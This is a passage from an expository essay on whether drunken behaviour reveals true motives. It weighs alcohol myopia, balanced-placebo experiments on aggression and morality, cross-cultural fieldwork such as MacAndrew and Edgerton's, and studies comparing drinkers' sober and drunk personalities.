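| Six drinks, and the table is joking about the promotion | 1 × 3 = 3 | 0.4 × 5 = 2 | Insults Ruth |
| Six drinks, and Ruth has just thanked him for covering for her | 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 | 1 × 5 = 5 | Toasts Ruth |
| Six drinks, and he is absorbed in a card game | 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 | 0.4 × 5 = 2 | Says nothing |

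Martin's motives and blood alcohol level are the same in the last three rows. A colleague who saw only the joke would conclude that he secretly envies Ruth, while one who saw only the thanks would conclude that he secretly adores her. Each would be right about one of his feelings but wrong to treat it as the whole truth about him. They couldn't use the saying *in vino veritas* to decide which scene to believe.

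The revealing reading is still partly right. If Martin felt no envy, the first column would be zero in every row, and no joke about the promotion could make him insult Ruth out of envy. With these weights, the insult shows that his envy is greater than 2, as it did in the simpler version. But an observer can conclude this only by knowing the weights, which depend on the conversation as well as the alcohol. If the joking had been loud enough to lower the weight of affection to 0.1, Tom, whose envy of 1 was too slight to show in the earlier example, would have insulted Ruth too, because his weighted restraint would have been only 0.5. The shock experiments also show that the motive a cue acts on may be no more than an ordinary readiness to hit back.

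The example also goes beyond the data, because no experimenter observed the same drunk man insulting someone under one cue and toasting her under another. The laboratory experiments compared groups who saw different cues, so they show that drinkers follow the prominent cue on average.

### Is narrowed attention the cause?

In most of these experiments, researchers change a cue, observe behavior, and infer what happened to attention. Wagner and colleagues checked this inference in their lottery experiment by tracking participants' eyes. When the odds were in large letters, drinkers looked at them longer, relative to the prizes, than sober participants did. Alcohol reduced gambling by 3.6 risky choices in that analysis, and the extra attention statistically accounted for about 1.3 of those, or roughly a third. The 1.3 estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 3.22 fewer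 risky choices to 0.01 fewer, which barely excludes no effect.

In *Effects of Alcohol on Sequential Information Processing*, Fleming, Bartholow and colleagues raise a more serious doubt about the earlier evidence. Many tests of alcohol myopia require people to divide their attention between things in different places. Drinkers might do badly because alcohol makes it hard to switch between tasks, even if they can take in as much as ever. Experiments that isolated spatial attention often failed to find the narrowing the theory predicts. In one, alcohol did not reduce the number of items in an array that people could keep in mind, but it did impair their memory for sequences.

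This suggested to Fleming and colleagues that alcohol might narrow attention in time, toward the most recent events. They gave 71 people a placebo or one of two doses of alcohol, which produced average breath alcohol levels of about 0.04 and 0.08 percent. The participants then heard high and low tones and pressed a button to classify each one, while electrodes recorded the P300, a brain response that grows when people update what they are holding in mind. In the placebo group, the P300 was more sensitive to whether a tone differed from the one two before it than to whether it differed from the one just before it. In the drinkers, the two differences had about equal effects. The drinkers also answered more slowly when a tone differed from the one just before it, but the placebo group did not.

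The last thing a drinker heard may therefore influence him unusually strongly, which would fit Martin's case, where someone had just mentioned the promotion. But the delay was small, about 16 milliseconds at the lower dose and 5 at the higher one, and the researchers did not find a larger effect at the larger dose. Classifying tones is also very different from deciding whether to humiliate a friend.

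Another criticism, from the psychologists Moss and Albery, is that the theory treats drinkers as interchangeable. People differ in what they expect alcohol to do to them, they argue, and a placebo group averages over these differences. A placebo might strongly affect the heavier drinkers in a group without changing the group's average. This is a fair objection to the claim that expectations play no part, but it is weaker against the gambling results, because people commonly believe that drink encourages gambling and the drinkers who saw prominent odds did the opposite.

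Sample size is a concern for the laboratory studies, which often have about 30 people in each group. One larger experiment, with 503 young women, supports the emphasis on conflict. The women read a sexual scenario and rated the strength of their reasons for and against having sex, first without knowing whether there was a condom and then after learning that there was none. Alcohol changed these ratings only the second time, when the lack of a condom gave the women a serious reason to stop.

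Supporters of the theory need to say in advance which cue will be prominent, or they can explain any result afterwards. Giancola, Josephs and colleagues' review *Alcohol Myopia Revisited* (2010) applies the theory to anxiety, drunk driving, suicide, overeating and smoking as well as to sex and aggression. With so many applications, a researcher could easily look at what a drinker did and then name the cue that must have caught his attention. More recent work on violence doesn't rely on the cue alone. *Self-Control, Intoxication and Violence*, a comparison of English and Swedish adolescents, concludes from the experimental literature that alcohol increases aggression only in certain people under certain conditions, and names both the drinker's self-control and the provocation he faces as factors.

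## Placebo experiments that separate alcohol from the belief in it

All the students at the slot machine believed they were drinking alcohol, so comparing the placebo group with those who got alcohol showed what the drug added to the belief. The experiment couldn't show what the belief did by itself, because nobody knowingly drank plain tonic. That comparison would help test the colleague's view that Martin was following a script, because a script should also affect people who only think they are drunk.

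### Four groups and four comparisons

*Loss of Control Drinking In Alcoholics* (Miller, 1995) credits a 1973 experiment by Marlatt, Demming and Reid with introducing the *balanced placebo design*, which varies separately what people drink and what they believe they are drinking. Suppose experimenters staged Martin's party with 100 men in each of four groups and counted the insults. The numbers are invented.

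| | The drink contains alcohol | The drink contains no alcohol |
|---|---|---|
| Experimenters say it does | Alcohol group: 30 insults | Placebo group: 18 insults |
| Experimenters say it doesn't | Unknowing drinkers: 22 insults | Control group: 10 insults |

In this example, the drug alone adds 12 insults, which is the difference between the unknowing drinkers and the control group, and the belief alone adds 8, which is the difference between the placebo group and the control group. The alcohol group has 20 more insults than the control group, which is the sum of the two effects. If it had 35 more, the other 15 would come from combining the drug and the belief. This might happen if the drug made people follow a script they could resist when sober.

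Marlatt's team gave alcoholics and social drinkers a taste test and secretly measured how much they drank. The amount depended on whether they thought the drinks contained alcohol, not on whether the drinks did. Most experts at the time assumed that alcohol itself set off an alcoholic's loss of control, so the result surprised them, and the design became popular.

### People notice that they are drunk

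The hardest group to create is the people who drink alcohol without knowing it. Most adults know how alcohol feels, so someone whose speech is slurred will not believe he drank only tonic. Lyvers and Maltzman, in *The balanced placebo design*, gave people enough vodka for a peak blood alcohol level of 0.05 percent, slightly lower than that of the students at the slot machine. The vodka affected these people's ratings of how much alcohol their drinks contained more than what the experimenters had told them did. In *An Evaluation of the Balanced Placebo Design in Alcohol Administration Research* (Sayette and colleagues, 1994), 44 percent of the people who drank alcohol after being told they would get none reported having had some.

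Someone who detects the lie about their drink may also distrust the rest of the experiment. The aggression researchers Taylor and Leonard suggested that such people watch their own behavior more closely and therefore hold back. If so, when unknowing drinkers behave like sober people, the drug may have no effect by itself, or suspicion may have cancelled its effect. Experimenters can avoid suspicion by using smaller doses, but then they learn little about someone who has had six drinks.

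*Improving credibility of instructions in the balanced placebo design* describes a possible remedy. The researchers gave 42 people alcohol, said that it wasn't alcohol, and told some of them, falsely, that a second drug was causing the sensations. The people who heard this story reported less intoxication and were slower to doubt the experimenters. However, this method replaces a belief about alcohol with a belief about another drug, which may bring its own expectations about how to behave.

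It is easier to convince people that a placebo contains alcohol, though this doesn't work reliably. In *Using Placebo Beverages in Group Alcohol Studies* (2018), 240 people drank placebos in groups of three, and over 99 percent reported afterwards that they had consumed alcohol. In *Effects of acute alcohol consumption on emotion recognition in social alcohol drinkers*, only 45 percent of the placebo drinkers who answered the question believed they had consumed alcohol.

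### Aggression in 30 experiments

*Effects of Alcohol on Human Aggression* (Bushman and Cooper, 1990) combined 30 experiments on men who were social drinkers. Most such experiments measured aggression with electric shocks, as the distraction studies did. The last column of the table covers only the studies that had all three groups (alcohol, placebo and control).

| Comparison | What differs | Average d | 95 percent confidence interval | d in three-group studies |
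|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol and control | Drug and belief | 0.25 | 0.11 to 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Alcohol and placebo | Drug, when everyone expects alcohol | 0.61 | 0.51 to 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Unknowing drinkers and control | Drug alone | 0.06 | −0.17 to 0.29 | |
| Placebo and control | Belief alone | 0.10 | −0.10 to 0.29 | −0.10 |

Bushman and Cooper conclude that alcohol causes aggression. They consider the first comparison the best estimate, because in ordinary life people who drink alcohol usually know it. Neither the drug alone nor the belief alone had a reliable effect, so they suggest that aggression may require both. But the estimate for the drug alone came from only four studies, and the estimate for the belief alone from six. In most of the studies that checked, participants' answers also showed that they could partly tell what they had drunk.

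The four averages are inconsistent because the rows come from different experiments. If the belief adds 0.10, and alcohol and the belief together add 0.25, alcohol should add about 0.15 to the effect of the belief, not 0.61. The figures from the three-group studies are more consistent. In those studies, the placebo drinkers were slightly less aggressive than the control group, and the alcohol group was only 0.11 above the control group, a difference that could be due to chance.

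The positive average for belief may come from a single dissertation (Alioto, 1974). Alioto gave nobody an active drug, but the people who expected alcohol were the most aggressive and those who expected marijuana were the least. This fits the scripted reading, since each group behaved as the reputation of its supposed drug would suggest. However, the effect (average d = 1.03) is so much larger than in the other studies that it needs replication.

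The experimenters' expectations may matter as well. When they didn't know who had received alcohol, the alcohol group was no more aggressive than the control group (d = −0.13), but when they did know, d was 0.46. Only 11 of the 30 reports gave this information, so the comparison is rough. The difference between the alcohol and placebo groups was also smaller when experimenters didn't know (0.28, compared with 0.76 when they did), but it was still reliable.

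Hull and Bond's 1986 meta-analysis, *Social and behavioral consequences of alcohol consumption and expectancy*, covered 34 articles that used the balanced placebo design. As Bushman and Cooper report, it found that drinking alcohol increased aggression but believing one had drunk it did not, although only five of the articles dealt with aggression. Hull and Bond still thought belief matters for behavior people normally inhibit, because people who think they are drunk may have an excuse to stop inhibiting it. For memory, they found no interaction between alcohol and belief, so alcohol's effect didn't depend on whether people thought they were drinking.

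According to Miller, the belief that one has drunk alcohol causes the social effects of drinking, including aggression, humor, sexual arousal and anxiety, while impaired movement and memory depend mostly on the amount of alcohol. Both meta-analyses contradict him on aggression.

### Revenge with hot sauce

Bègue, Subra and colleagues (2008), in *A message in a bottle*, suspected that earlier studies had missed the effect of belief because too many participants saw through the deception, so they designed a more convincing one. They invented a company called Stat-Food, hired men in Grenoble to taste its products, and gave them cocktails with no alcohol, a moderate dose or a high dose, aiming for blood alcohol levels of 0, 0.05 and 0.1 percent. At each dose, they told some of the men that the cocktails contained no alcohol, others that they contained two or three glasses of vodka, and the rest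 five or six. The nine resulting groups had 116 men in total.

The men who drank alcohol without knowing it were told they were trying a new product for people who like the taste of alcohol but want to avoid it. This explained the taste, and loud music and small tasks kept the men from noticing how they felt. Bègue and colleagues excluded only six men for doubting what they had drunk.

An accomplice of the experimenters, posing as another taster, kicked the participant's chair and put far too much hot sauce in his mashed potatoes. A second accomplice urged the participant to take revenge, and he could then season the first accomplice's portion, alone and behind a screen. The more vodka the men thought they had drunk, the more hot sauce and salt they added. The amount they had actually drunk made no difference. But the effect of belief only just reached statistical significance (p < 0.05),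 so a single study of this size is not strong evidence for it.

Men who said in an earlier telephone interview that they were physically aggressive also added more. This supports the ordinary view that dispositions predict behavior, though the relation weakened when the researchers left out two extreme cases.

An excuse is most useful in front of other people, so it is a slightly odd explanation for what a man does behind a screen to someone he doesn't expect to meet again. He might still want an excuse for himself. The men did seem to think they had done something wrong, because they later admitted to an average of 3.7 doses of hot sauce when they had used 5.9. Bègue and colleagues also cite research in which viewers of alcohol advertisements judged another person's behavior as more hostile. Perhaps the thought of having drunk alcohol brings aggression to mind before anyone looks for an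 excuse.

The absence of a drug effect agrees with what Bushman and Cooper found under similar conditions, though it seems to contradict their overall result. In Grenoble the experimenters in the tasting room didn't know what was in the glasses, the participants had plenty of distractions, and the victim couldn't retaliate. In the pooled experiments, when something distracted the men while they drank, the alcohol group was about as aggressive as the control group (d −0.03). When the opponent couldn't hit back, the alcohol group was not reliably more aggressive than the placebo group (d 0.13).

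Timing may also explain the result, because the men seasoned the dish an average of 37 minutes after drinking, when some may already have been sobering up. The provocation was also so blatant that sober men may have wanted revenge as much as drunk ones. Alcohol myopia would predict little effect in that case, because nearly every cue favored retaliation.

### What people would do for money

Belief can influence what people say they would do, even when nobody provokes them. In *Alcohol and morality*, Paruzel-Czachura, Pypno and Sorokowski (2023) asked 329 people in Poland how much money it would take for them to do unpleasant things in secret. The scale ran from 1 (would do it for free) to 7 (would not do it for any amount of money). The care questions were about harming others, such as kicking a dog hard in the head, and the purity questions were about acts that people find degrading or contaminating.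 The study had alcohol, placebo and control groups, but no group that drank alcohol without knowing it. Breath alcohol averaged about 0.054 percent in the alcohol group, and the placebo group blew into a rigged breathalyzer.

| Reluctance to violate norms of | Control | Placebo | Alcohol | p for any difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 6.33 | 6.03 | 6.01 | 0.019 |
| Purity | 5.98 | 5.75 | 5.43 | 0.004 |
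| Fairness | 5.73 | 5.66 | 5.86 | 0.448 |
| Loyalty | 6.05 | 5.93 | 5.96 | 0.685 |
| Authority | 5.00 | 4.68 | 5.06 | 0.101 |

Averaged over all five kinds of norm, the groups did not differ reliably (p = 0.194), but the effect of group depended on the kind of norm (p < 0.001). For care, the control group scored higher than both the placebo group (d 0.32, p = 0.048) and the alcohol group (d 0.35, p = 0.031). For purity, the only significant difference reported between two groups was between control and alcohol (d 0.46, p = 0.003). After a strict correction for the number of tests, only the purity result remained significant. The researchers had also added this questionnaire to a larger study after registering its plan, so other laboratories should repeat the test before anyone relies on the result.

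Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues conclude that one strong drink makes people more willing to do harm. But on the care questions, the placebo group, who only expected alcohol, scored almost the same as the people who drank it. If the care result is real, belief explains it better than alcohol does. On the purity questions, the placebo group scored between the other two groups, and the experiment is too imprecise to show how much of the change came from belief and how much from alcohol.

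When the researchers later asked the placebo drinkers which group they had been in, 65.8 percent guessed correctly. This figure may overstate how many had doubts while answering the questions, because the researchers asked only after explaining the study. The researchers found the same pattern when they left out everyone who guessed correctly, though only 39 placebo drinkers remained.

A lower score may reflect more candid answers rather than changed values. People tend to give respectable answers to questions about morality, and the researchers suggest that alcohol may make them less inclined to do so. A drinker who names a price for kicking a dog could be more candid than a sober participant who refuses. This would fit the view that intoxication reveals true motives, and it could apply to placebo drinkers too if believing they have drunk alcohol is enough to make people less guarded.

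### Placebo drinkers who watch themselves

A placebo may fail to make people aggressive because it makes them careful. *Understanding alcohol expectancy effects* (2006), a summary of a symposium organized by the psychologist Maria Testa, reports evidence that placebo drinkers expect their thinking to suffer and compensate by paying closer attention to the situation. Suppose a man believes he is drunk. He feels freer to be rude, which raises his aggression by 0.3, but he also watches his words, which lowers it by 0.4. The observed effect would be −0.1, the same as in the three-group studies. Someone who has drunk alcohol may try to be just as careful but fail, because alcohol impairs the attention this requires.

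If this explanation is right, comparing the placebo and control groups underestimates how much the script encourages bad behavior, and comparing the alcohol and placebo groups overestimates the drug's effect. But a supporter of the scripted reading could use hidden vigilance to explain away any disappointing result, so it needs independent evidence. John Curtin presented some at the symposium, from research in which placebo drinkers seemed to monitor themselves more and performed better as a result.

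Bushman and Cooper consider a physiological version of the same idea. The taste and smell of alcohol may trigger a learned reaction that prepares the body to counteract the drug. People given a placebo would have this reaction with no alcohol to counteract, which would make them calmer than the control group. People who drank alcohol without knowing it should then have been especially aggressive, because they would not have this reaction, but they were not.

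*Intoxication without anticipation* (2021) describes a newer attempt to give people alcohol without their knowledge, using grain alcohol and a new way of masking it. The researchers assigned 100 people to the four groups of the balanced design. Alcohol itself impaired inhibitory control, the ability to hold back a response, more than the belief that they had drunk it did. Only the belief made alcohol-related cues draw more attention. Both increased craving, but only alcohol itself led people to drink more afterwards, which contradicts the result that made the design famous.

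The increase in craving accounted for part of this extra drinking, but the loss of inhibitory control did not. At least in this experiment, people drank more partly because alcohol strengthened their wish to drink, not just because they could no longer restrain a wish they already had. This is closer to the view that alcohol alters motives.

### How much the script can explain

We can roughly estimate how much of the effect comes from belief by dividing the change produced by a placebo by the change produced by alcohol that people know they are drinking. In the Polish study, belief's share is 94 percent for care (0.30 out of 0.32) and 42 percent for purity (0.23 out of 0.55). In the three-group studies of aggression it is zero, since the placebo drinkers were slightly calmer than the control group. In Grenoble, belief accounted for the whole effect. The percentages are imprecise, because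 each difference in the care scores is uncertain by about 0.25 points in either direction.

The scripted reading therefore explains more of some drunken behaviors than others. It explains little of the impairment of memory, movement and inhibitory control. It may explain much of what people say they would be willing to do, and perhaps some acts of revenge. In the pooled experiments, it explains almost none of the usual increase in aggression, unless vigilance is hiding its effect.

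Martin's insult was aggressive, so on this evidence the script is unlikely to explain all of it. The experiments may still underestimate the script's effect, because Martin drank among colleagues who forgive drunk people for being rude. An experiment that deceives only the drinker cannot measure how much his colleagues' tolerance encouraged him.

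## How drunken behavior differs between societies

Anthropologists can watch people drink among the neighbors who will later forgive them or hold them to account. In 1969 the social scientists Craig MacAndrew and Robert Edgerton collected many such observations in the book *Drunken Comportment*. They wanted to refute the theory that alcohol "unshackles the primordial beast", in the words of Time's *The Rules of Drunkenness*.

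MacAndrew and Edgerton reasoned that if alcohol suppressed the conscience by acting on the brain, drunk people should behave much the same way everywhere. They accepted that alcohol makes drinkers clumsy, but the way drinkers treat other people varies widely between societies. Mandelbaum (1965), in *Alcohol and Culture*, had already pointed out that drink commonly makes Japanese men affectionate and often makes the Papago, a people of the American Southwest, aggressive. MacAndrew and Edgerton concluded that people learn from their society how to behave when drunk.

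### The same people on different occasions

The anthropologist Dwight Heath studied the Camba of eastern Bolivia in the 1950s, and Mandelbaum summarizes his findings. The Camba drank an undiluted sugar-cane spirit that was 89 percent alcohol, in bouts that could last a whole weekend. A man might pass out several times, wake up and quickly drink himself into a stupor again. Hague reports in *The tippling point* that there were no arguments and no sexual or verbal aggression at these parties, only pleasant conversation or silence.

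The Camba did not fight when drunk, which is evidence against the idea that alcohol releases hostility in everyone. But drinking could still reveal true motives if the Camba had little hostility to reveal. Comparing two societies cannot rule this out, because their members also differ when sober. Following the same people from one setting to another is more informative.

*Alcohol and Disinhibition* (Room and Collins, 1983) collects the papers and discussions from a conference on this question. In one chapter, the anthropologist Mac Marshall reviews fieldwork that supports MacAndrew and Edgerton. Among the Chippewa of Minnesota, the researcher Westermeyer saw two styles of drinking. With white friends or in white bars, Chippewa drinkers were restrained and behaved much as they did sober. In Indian bars, they might talk loudly and stagger after one or two drinks, and later weep or fight. He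 saw the same person drink in both styles in one evening. When acquaintances unexpectedly ran into Westermeyer in an Indian bar, they dropped the drunken manner until the conversation ended.

A change of company also changes the cues, so alcohol myopia could explain why a drinker became quieter. It less easily explains why a man staggers after one drink but stops when an acquaintance walks in, because he seems to be performing part of his drunkenness.

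Performance is a less likely explanation for what Ruth Bunzel saw in Chichicastenango, a town in Guatemala. Men who drank during religious ceremonies sometimes needed help getting around, yet they kept their dignity and carried out their duties. When the same men drank for pleasure, they were more inclined to weep, quarrel and make sexual advances. Since they were also drunk at the ceremonies, something other than the presence of alcohol made the difference, but Marshall doesn't compare how much they drank in the two settings.

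Drunken behavior can also change within a few generations. On the Pacific island of Rarotonga, men and women once held large parties with home-brewed beer. Older islanders told the sociologist Edwin Lemert that these parties led to too much adultery and too many illegitimate children. One man in one village took the lead in excluding women, and the custom changed. Men then drank in small groups in the bush, controlled themselves fairly well and expelled anyone who didn't. MacAndrew and Edgerton also use Rarotonga as an example, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because excluding women would have made adultery rarer at these parties even if the men's restraint when drunk had not changed.

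### Time out and its limits

MacAndrew and Edgerton explained such differences with the idea of *time out*. In some societies, people can escape ordinary accountability for a while by getting drunk. Neighbors who would never tolerate an insult from a sober man blame the alcohol if he is drunk, and he knows they will.

At the conference, MacAndrew stressed that others can refuse to grant a drinker time out. He had overheard a woman in a university cafeteria ask a man what had got into him the night before. When the man said he had been pretty smashed, she asked whether that was the best he could do. A drinker can misjudge how much his drunkenness will excuse.

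Even where drunkenness usually excuses misbehavior, the excuse has limits. MacAndrew and Edgerton noted that in societies where drunkenness brings sexual license, drinkers still obey incest rules, even with distant relatives whom an outsider wouldn't recognize as kin. To obey such a rule, a drinker has to know who the other person is, remember how they are related and hold back. Lemert found that Salish drinkers on the Pacific coast of North America sobered up abruptly when somebody had to start a motor or steer a boat through dangerous water. British drinkers seem to follow rules too. Drinkaware's *Drunken Nights Out* (2014) describes their behavior on such nights as highly structured, despite its reputation for chaos.

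In the threshold example, a total loss of control would mean that k, the share of restraint still working, had fallen to zero. A drinker would then act on any impulse, even one as slight as Tom's. Drinkers still observe some limits, so their loss of control can't be total, but it could be partial. Suppose the incest rule has a strength of 20 when a man is sober and 8 after six drinks. That is still more than enough to stop an impulse of 3. So he could lose more than half his restraint and break only the weaker rules, much as the revealing reading would predict.

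That reading is less able to explain limits that depend on a person's role. Among the Yankton Sioux, according to a 1965 study that Marshall cites, people accepted drunkenness as an excuse for aggression in men and for sexual license in women. A drug that merely weakened restraint should release both kinds of behavior in both sexes, unless men and women already had different motives or restraints. Similarly, young men on the Micronesian island of Truk brawled when drunk but stopped brawling in their mid-thirties, although they drank about as much as before. Their neighbors ridiculed any man who continued past that age. Marshall insists that the men's inhibitions had not grown stronger with age, but he did not measure them, and ageing could calm a man down even without ridicule.

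### Excuses for old grudges

The Trukese also show how little alcohol a drunken fight requires. When Marshall drank with young men there, they passed a cup around a circle. Several times he saw someone hold back, take perhaps one drink and then attack another man or go down to the village to make trouble. Holding back helped, because a man who could hardly stand would lose the fight. One drink was still enough to make a man drunk by local standards, and the Trukese call a drunk crazy.

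People learn this role early. Trukese boys of eight to ten sniffed empty bottles, staggered about shouting war cries and collapsed in giggles. A young man of the Teton Sioux recalled that when he first got drunk, at 14, he threw away his hat on the way home because he had seen drunks do that. By his account, he was imitating them rather than acting on a suppressed wish that the beer had released.

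A society's expectations about drunken behavior explain why a man who has been drinking feels free to attack someone, but not why he wants to. In the Chimbu region of Papua New Guinea, Marshall saw clans negotiate compensation after fatal road accidents. Young men would have a few drinks, without getting really drunk, and insult the other clan's elders. That could start a fight, which Marshall thought they had been looking for before they drank.

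Lemert's account of the Salish, which he offered as an objection to the idea of time out, is even closer to Martin's case. The Salish remembered the harm that drunk people had done to them, such as an eye lost in a brawl or a baby burned after its father knocked it out of its crib. They were most likely to confront the offender and seek revenge when they were drunk themselves. An observer who inferred a hidden grudge from the outburst would have been right, whether alcohol weakened their restraint or gave them an excuse.

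So the revealing and scripted readings can both be true of one act, and perhaps both are true of Martin's insult.

Lemert also doubted that a lack of punishment shows forgiveness. He thought many Indian communities did little about drunken violence because nobody had the authority to stop it. The victims still held the offender accountable, and an anthropologist who left before the next drinking party might never have learned this.

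### Why one society's drunks are peaceful and another's are not

If people learn how to behave when drunk, that still leaves the question of why different societies teach such different behavior. At the 1981 conference, the psychologist Alan Marlatt asked whether the strictest societies allow the wildest drunkenness because their members have the most to suppress. MacAndrew replied that there was no clear relation. Some very repressive societies allow hardly any time out from their rules, while in others people break the rules often when sober and even more when drunk. He made this remark in a discussion and gave no figures, but it counts against the idea that drinking releases what people suppress when sober.

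A common account contrasts "wet" societies, where drinking is an ordinary part of daily life, with "dry" ones, where people set alcohol apart as something special. *Intoxication and bad behaviour* (Room, 2001) discusses problems with this contrast and calls for studies that compare what people in different societies expect from intoxication. A single label fits some countries badly. According to Mandelbaum, the French of the 1960s treated wine as a food and drank it at the family table, but drank cognac in other company. In a town in Rajasthan, in western India, the Rajputs kept up a warrior tradition of drinking, while the Brahmans drank very little alcohol and many openly took hashish. Yet much of the research reviewed in *Defining “drinking culture”* (2016) treats drinking cultures as if they belonged to whole nations.

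Room looks instead at what a society thinks drunkenness is and how far it excuses people. Some peoples liken it to possession by spirits. Canadian courts have used a more rational version of the same idea, treating extreme intoxication as potentially "akin to automatism", in which the body acts without the person's control. Room thinks drunkenness is an excuse in English-speaking societies, but not a very good one. He finds that people often feign drunkenness where it is a better excuse, and that those who do so tend to have less power, such as the young in societies that favor their elders. The young men of Truk fit this description.

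Beliefs about alcohol also change over time. Harry Levine argues in Room and Collins's volume that eighteenth-century Americans thought drink made people clumsy, and that the belief that it made them violent arose in the nineteenth century. Another participant objected that most of the evidence concerned Massachusetts. The historian Susanna Barrows added that people in Britain and France increasingly blamed drink for violence while violence was declining. If she is right, the belief did not simply reflect what people saw drinkers do.

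Marshall suspects that Europeans spread their beliefs about drunkenness along with alcohol. Thomas Nash, an English writer of the late sixteenth century, listed eight kinds of drunkard, including the ape, the lion and the swine. Almost four centuries later, villagers in Peru and Mexico told anthropologists that a drinker's blood turns into that of a monkey, then a lion, then a pig. Marshall admits that the connection is speculative. But if many societies copied their drunken behavior from the same colonists, they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent cases would be.

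### What fieldwork misses

MacAndrew and Edgerton relied largely on other people's fieldwork and sometimes drew conclusions it didn't support. They dismissed the possibility that peoples differ biologically in their response to alcohol, partly by describing drinking on the atoll of Ifaluk as unlike drinking on neighboring islands. Marshall, who agrees with their general argument, says the historical evidence doesn't support that description. He also reports that studies of biological differences had reached no clear result by the early 1980s, though such differences could hardly explain why the same man behaves differently in two bars.

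The original observations also have weaknesses. Goodwin, in *The Elephant in the Room*, cites Dwight Heath's remark that none of the anthropologists at one conference who had published on drinking had originally set out to study it. Goodwin also discusses Robin Room's charge that ethnographers "deflate" alcohol problems by emphasizing the sociable side of drinking. The anthropologist Michael Agar replied that this charge assumes somebody has an accurate picture of the problem to compare with the ethnographers' picture. His point is reasonable for impressions, but injuries and deaths can be counted, and an observer at a Camba party may not have seen what happened in people's homes afterward.

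Differences in dose also complicate the comparisons. Passing out may partly explain why men who drink 89 percent alcohol are peaceful. Lemert describes controlled drinking in the interior of Tahiti, but people there drank weak home brew and feared the police.

Fieldwork can show that people learn how to behave when drunk, because the same people behave differently depending on the company and the occasion. But it can't rule out an effect of alcohol itself. An anthropologist who sees calm drinkers doesn't know whether alcohol had no effect on their restraint or whether custom outweighed the effect, because there is no comparison group that was secretly given a nonalcoholic drink.

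At the conference, Cindy Ehlers of the Salk Institute gave two reasons to think that alcohol itself affects how drunk people behave. She said that tranquilizers such as Valium, which act rather like alcohol, can provoke a similar reaction in people who become violent when drunk, even if they have never taken the tranquilizer before. She also knew of no culture that described morphine as especially disinhibiting, though it too makes people feel very different and has its own rituals. If societies could teach people to associate disinhibition with any altered state, some should have done so with morphine. Marshall fully agreed that alcohol itself might have some disinhibiting effect.

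Other participants suggested that alcohol contributes a burst of arousal early in drinking. The philosopher Herbert Fingarette asked why arousal wouldn't make a citizen obey the law more enthusiastically. Stephen Woods, who had reviewed the physiological research, conceded that arousal alone could not explain why people break rules.

Alcohol myopia, the narrowing of attention by drink, better explains how drug and custom might combine. Societies differ in the standards of conduct that a drinker may lose sight of, and in how they remind him of them. A man drinking at a ceremony in Chichicastenango is reminded of his duties throughout, while at a bar he is surrounded by music and strangers. The same narrowed attention could make him dignified at the ceremony and quarrelsome at the bar. *Drunken Comportment* therefore refutes the idea that alcohol releases the same impulses in everyone, but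 not the view that alcohol weakens self-control, which predicts that drunken behavior will vary with the surroundings.

Marshall proposed a way to separate the effects of alcohol from the effects of beliefs about it. He suggested repeating the placebo experiments on sexual arousal in several societies of Papua New Guinea where women rather than men are expected to make sexual advances. If beliefs about alcohol produce the arousal, women in those societies should respond more strongly than men to a placebo.

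## Comparing the same people drunk and sober

Custom and belief cannot explain why Martin insults Ruth while Tom, who has drunk just as much at the same table, says nothing. The obvious explanation is that the two men already differed when sober. Researchers can test this by measuring people when they are sober and checking whether the results predict how they behave when drunk.

### What a match would mean

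To explain the insults at the party, a researcher would need to have asked the guests beforehand how much they resented Ruth and how often they said things they regretted. Resentful people may also be impulsive, so a correlation between the insults and only one of these measures could mislead. If only the regret scores predicted the insults when both measures were considered together, the insults came from guests with weak restraint, like Clara in the threshold example.

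A mismatch would be harder to interpret. It would fit the rival readings, but the researcher could also have missed a resentment that a guest hid or had never noticed. Supporters of the view that drunkenness reveals true motives therefore wouldn't have to give it up at once.

Even when people's drunken behavior matches their sober behavior, it may tell us little new. If the people who insult Ruth at the party also disparage her at the office, anyone could have learned as much from watching them sober. Drunken behavior is revealing only if it matches people's private motives better than their sober behavior does. Most experiments test only the weaker claim that sober differences between people persist when they drink.

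### How drinkers and observers rate personality

Winograd and colleagues tested whether other people can see a drinker's personality change. They invited 156 people to the laboratory in 43 groups of same-sex friends. Half the groups drank vodka and Sprite, mixed to produce a blood alcohol level of about 0.09 percent, and the rest drank plain Sprite. The friends then discussed questions and worked on logic puzzles designed to bring out a range of traits. Trained raters watched the recordings and assessed the participants on three personality measures.

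Two weeks before the session, participants described their typical sober and drunk personalities, and they rated themselves again during it. The measures covered the five broad factors psychologists commonly use to describe personality.

| Factor | Drinkers' own reports | Trained observers |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | Higher | Higher on all three measures |
| Emotional stability | Higher | Higher on one measure |
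| Conscientiousness | Lower | No reliable difference |
| Openness | Lower | No reliable difference |
| Agreeableness | Lower, but only in the description from two weeks earlier | No reliable difference |

The last row is the most relevant to Martin. People said drinking typically makes them less agreeable, but their ratings during the session didn't show it. They may have been describing a stereotype or remembering worse evenings. In the laboratory, they were solving puzzles with friends and had little reason to be disagreeable.

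Winograd told the Association for Psychological Science that both sides were partly right, since the drinkers felt internal changes that the raters couldn't see. This is plausible for emotional stability, because a person can feel calmer without looking it. But the researchers couldn't rule out that drinkers reported the changes they expected. Self-ratings also seem to depend on how researchers collect them. According to its title, a paper announced in the University of Silesia's *Publikacja w Current Psychology* (2022) found that a strong alcoholic drink does not influence how people rate themselves on the five factors. People who have just had a drink may answer such questions about themselves in general, while asking them what they are typically like when drunk invites them to describe a difference.

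Observers rated the drinkers as more gregarious, assertive and active than the sober participants, but otherwise much the same. These ratings suggest that people keep largely the same character when drunk. They are weak support for a hidden self, because the experiment offers no sign that the drinkers had been hiding their extra sociability when sober, and alcohol may simply have made the evening more fun.

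Even the continuity is less certain than it looks, because the raters compared drinkers with different people who were sober. Suppose alcohol lowered Anna's agreeableness from 6 to 4 and raised Ben's from 4 to 6. Their average would stay at 5, so a comparison of groups would show no difference even though both had changed.

### Would a drunk person push the man off the bridge?

In *The drunk utilitarian*, Duke and Bègue (2015) asked 103 people in two Grenoble bars about a moral dilemma and measured their blood alcohol. In the footbridge version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a large man into its path. Philosophers call pushing him the utilitarian choice because it saves the most lives. People with more alcohol in their blood were more willing to sacrifice one person for five. The correlation was 0.31, which means blood alcohol accounted for roughly a tenth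 of the variation in their answers.

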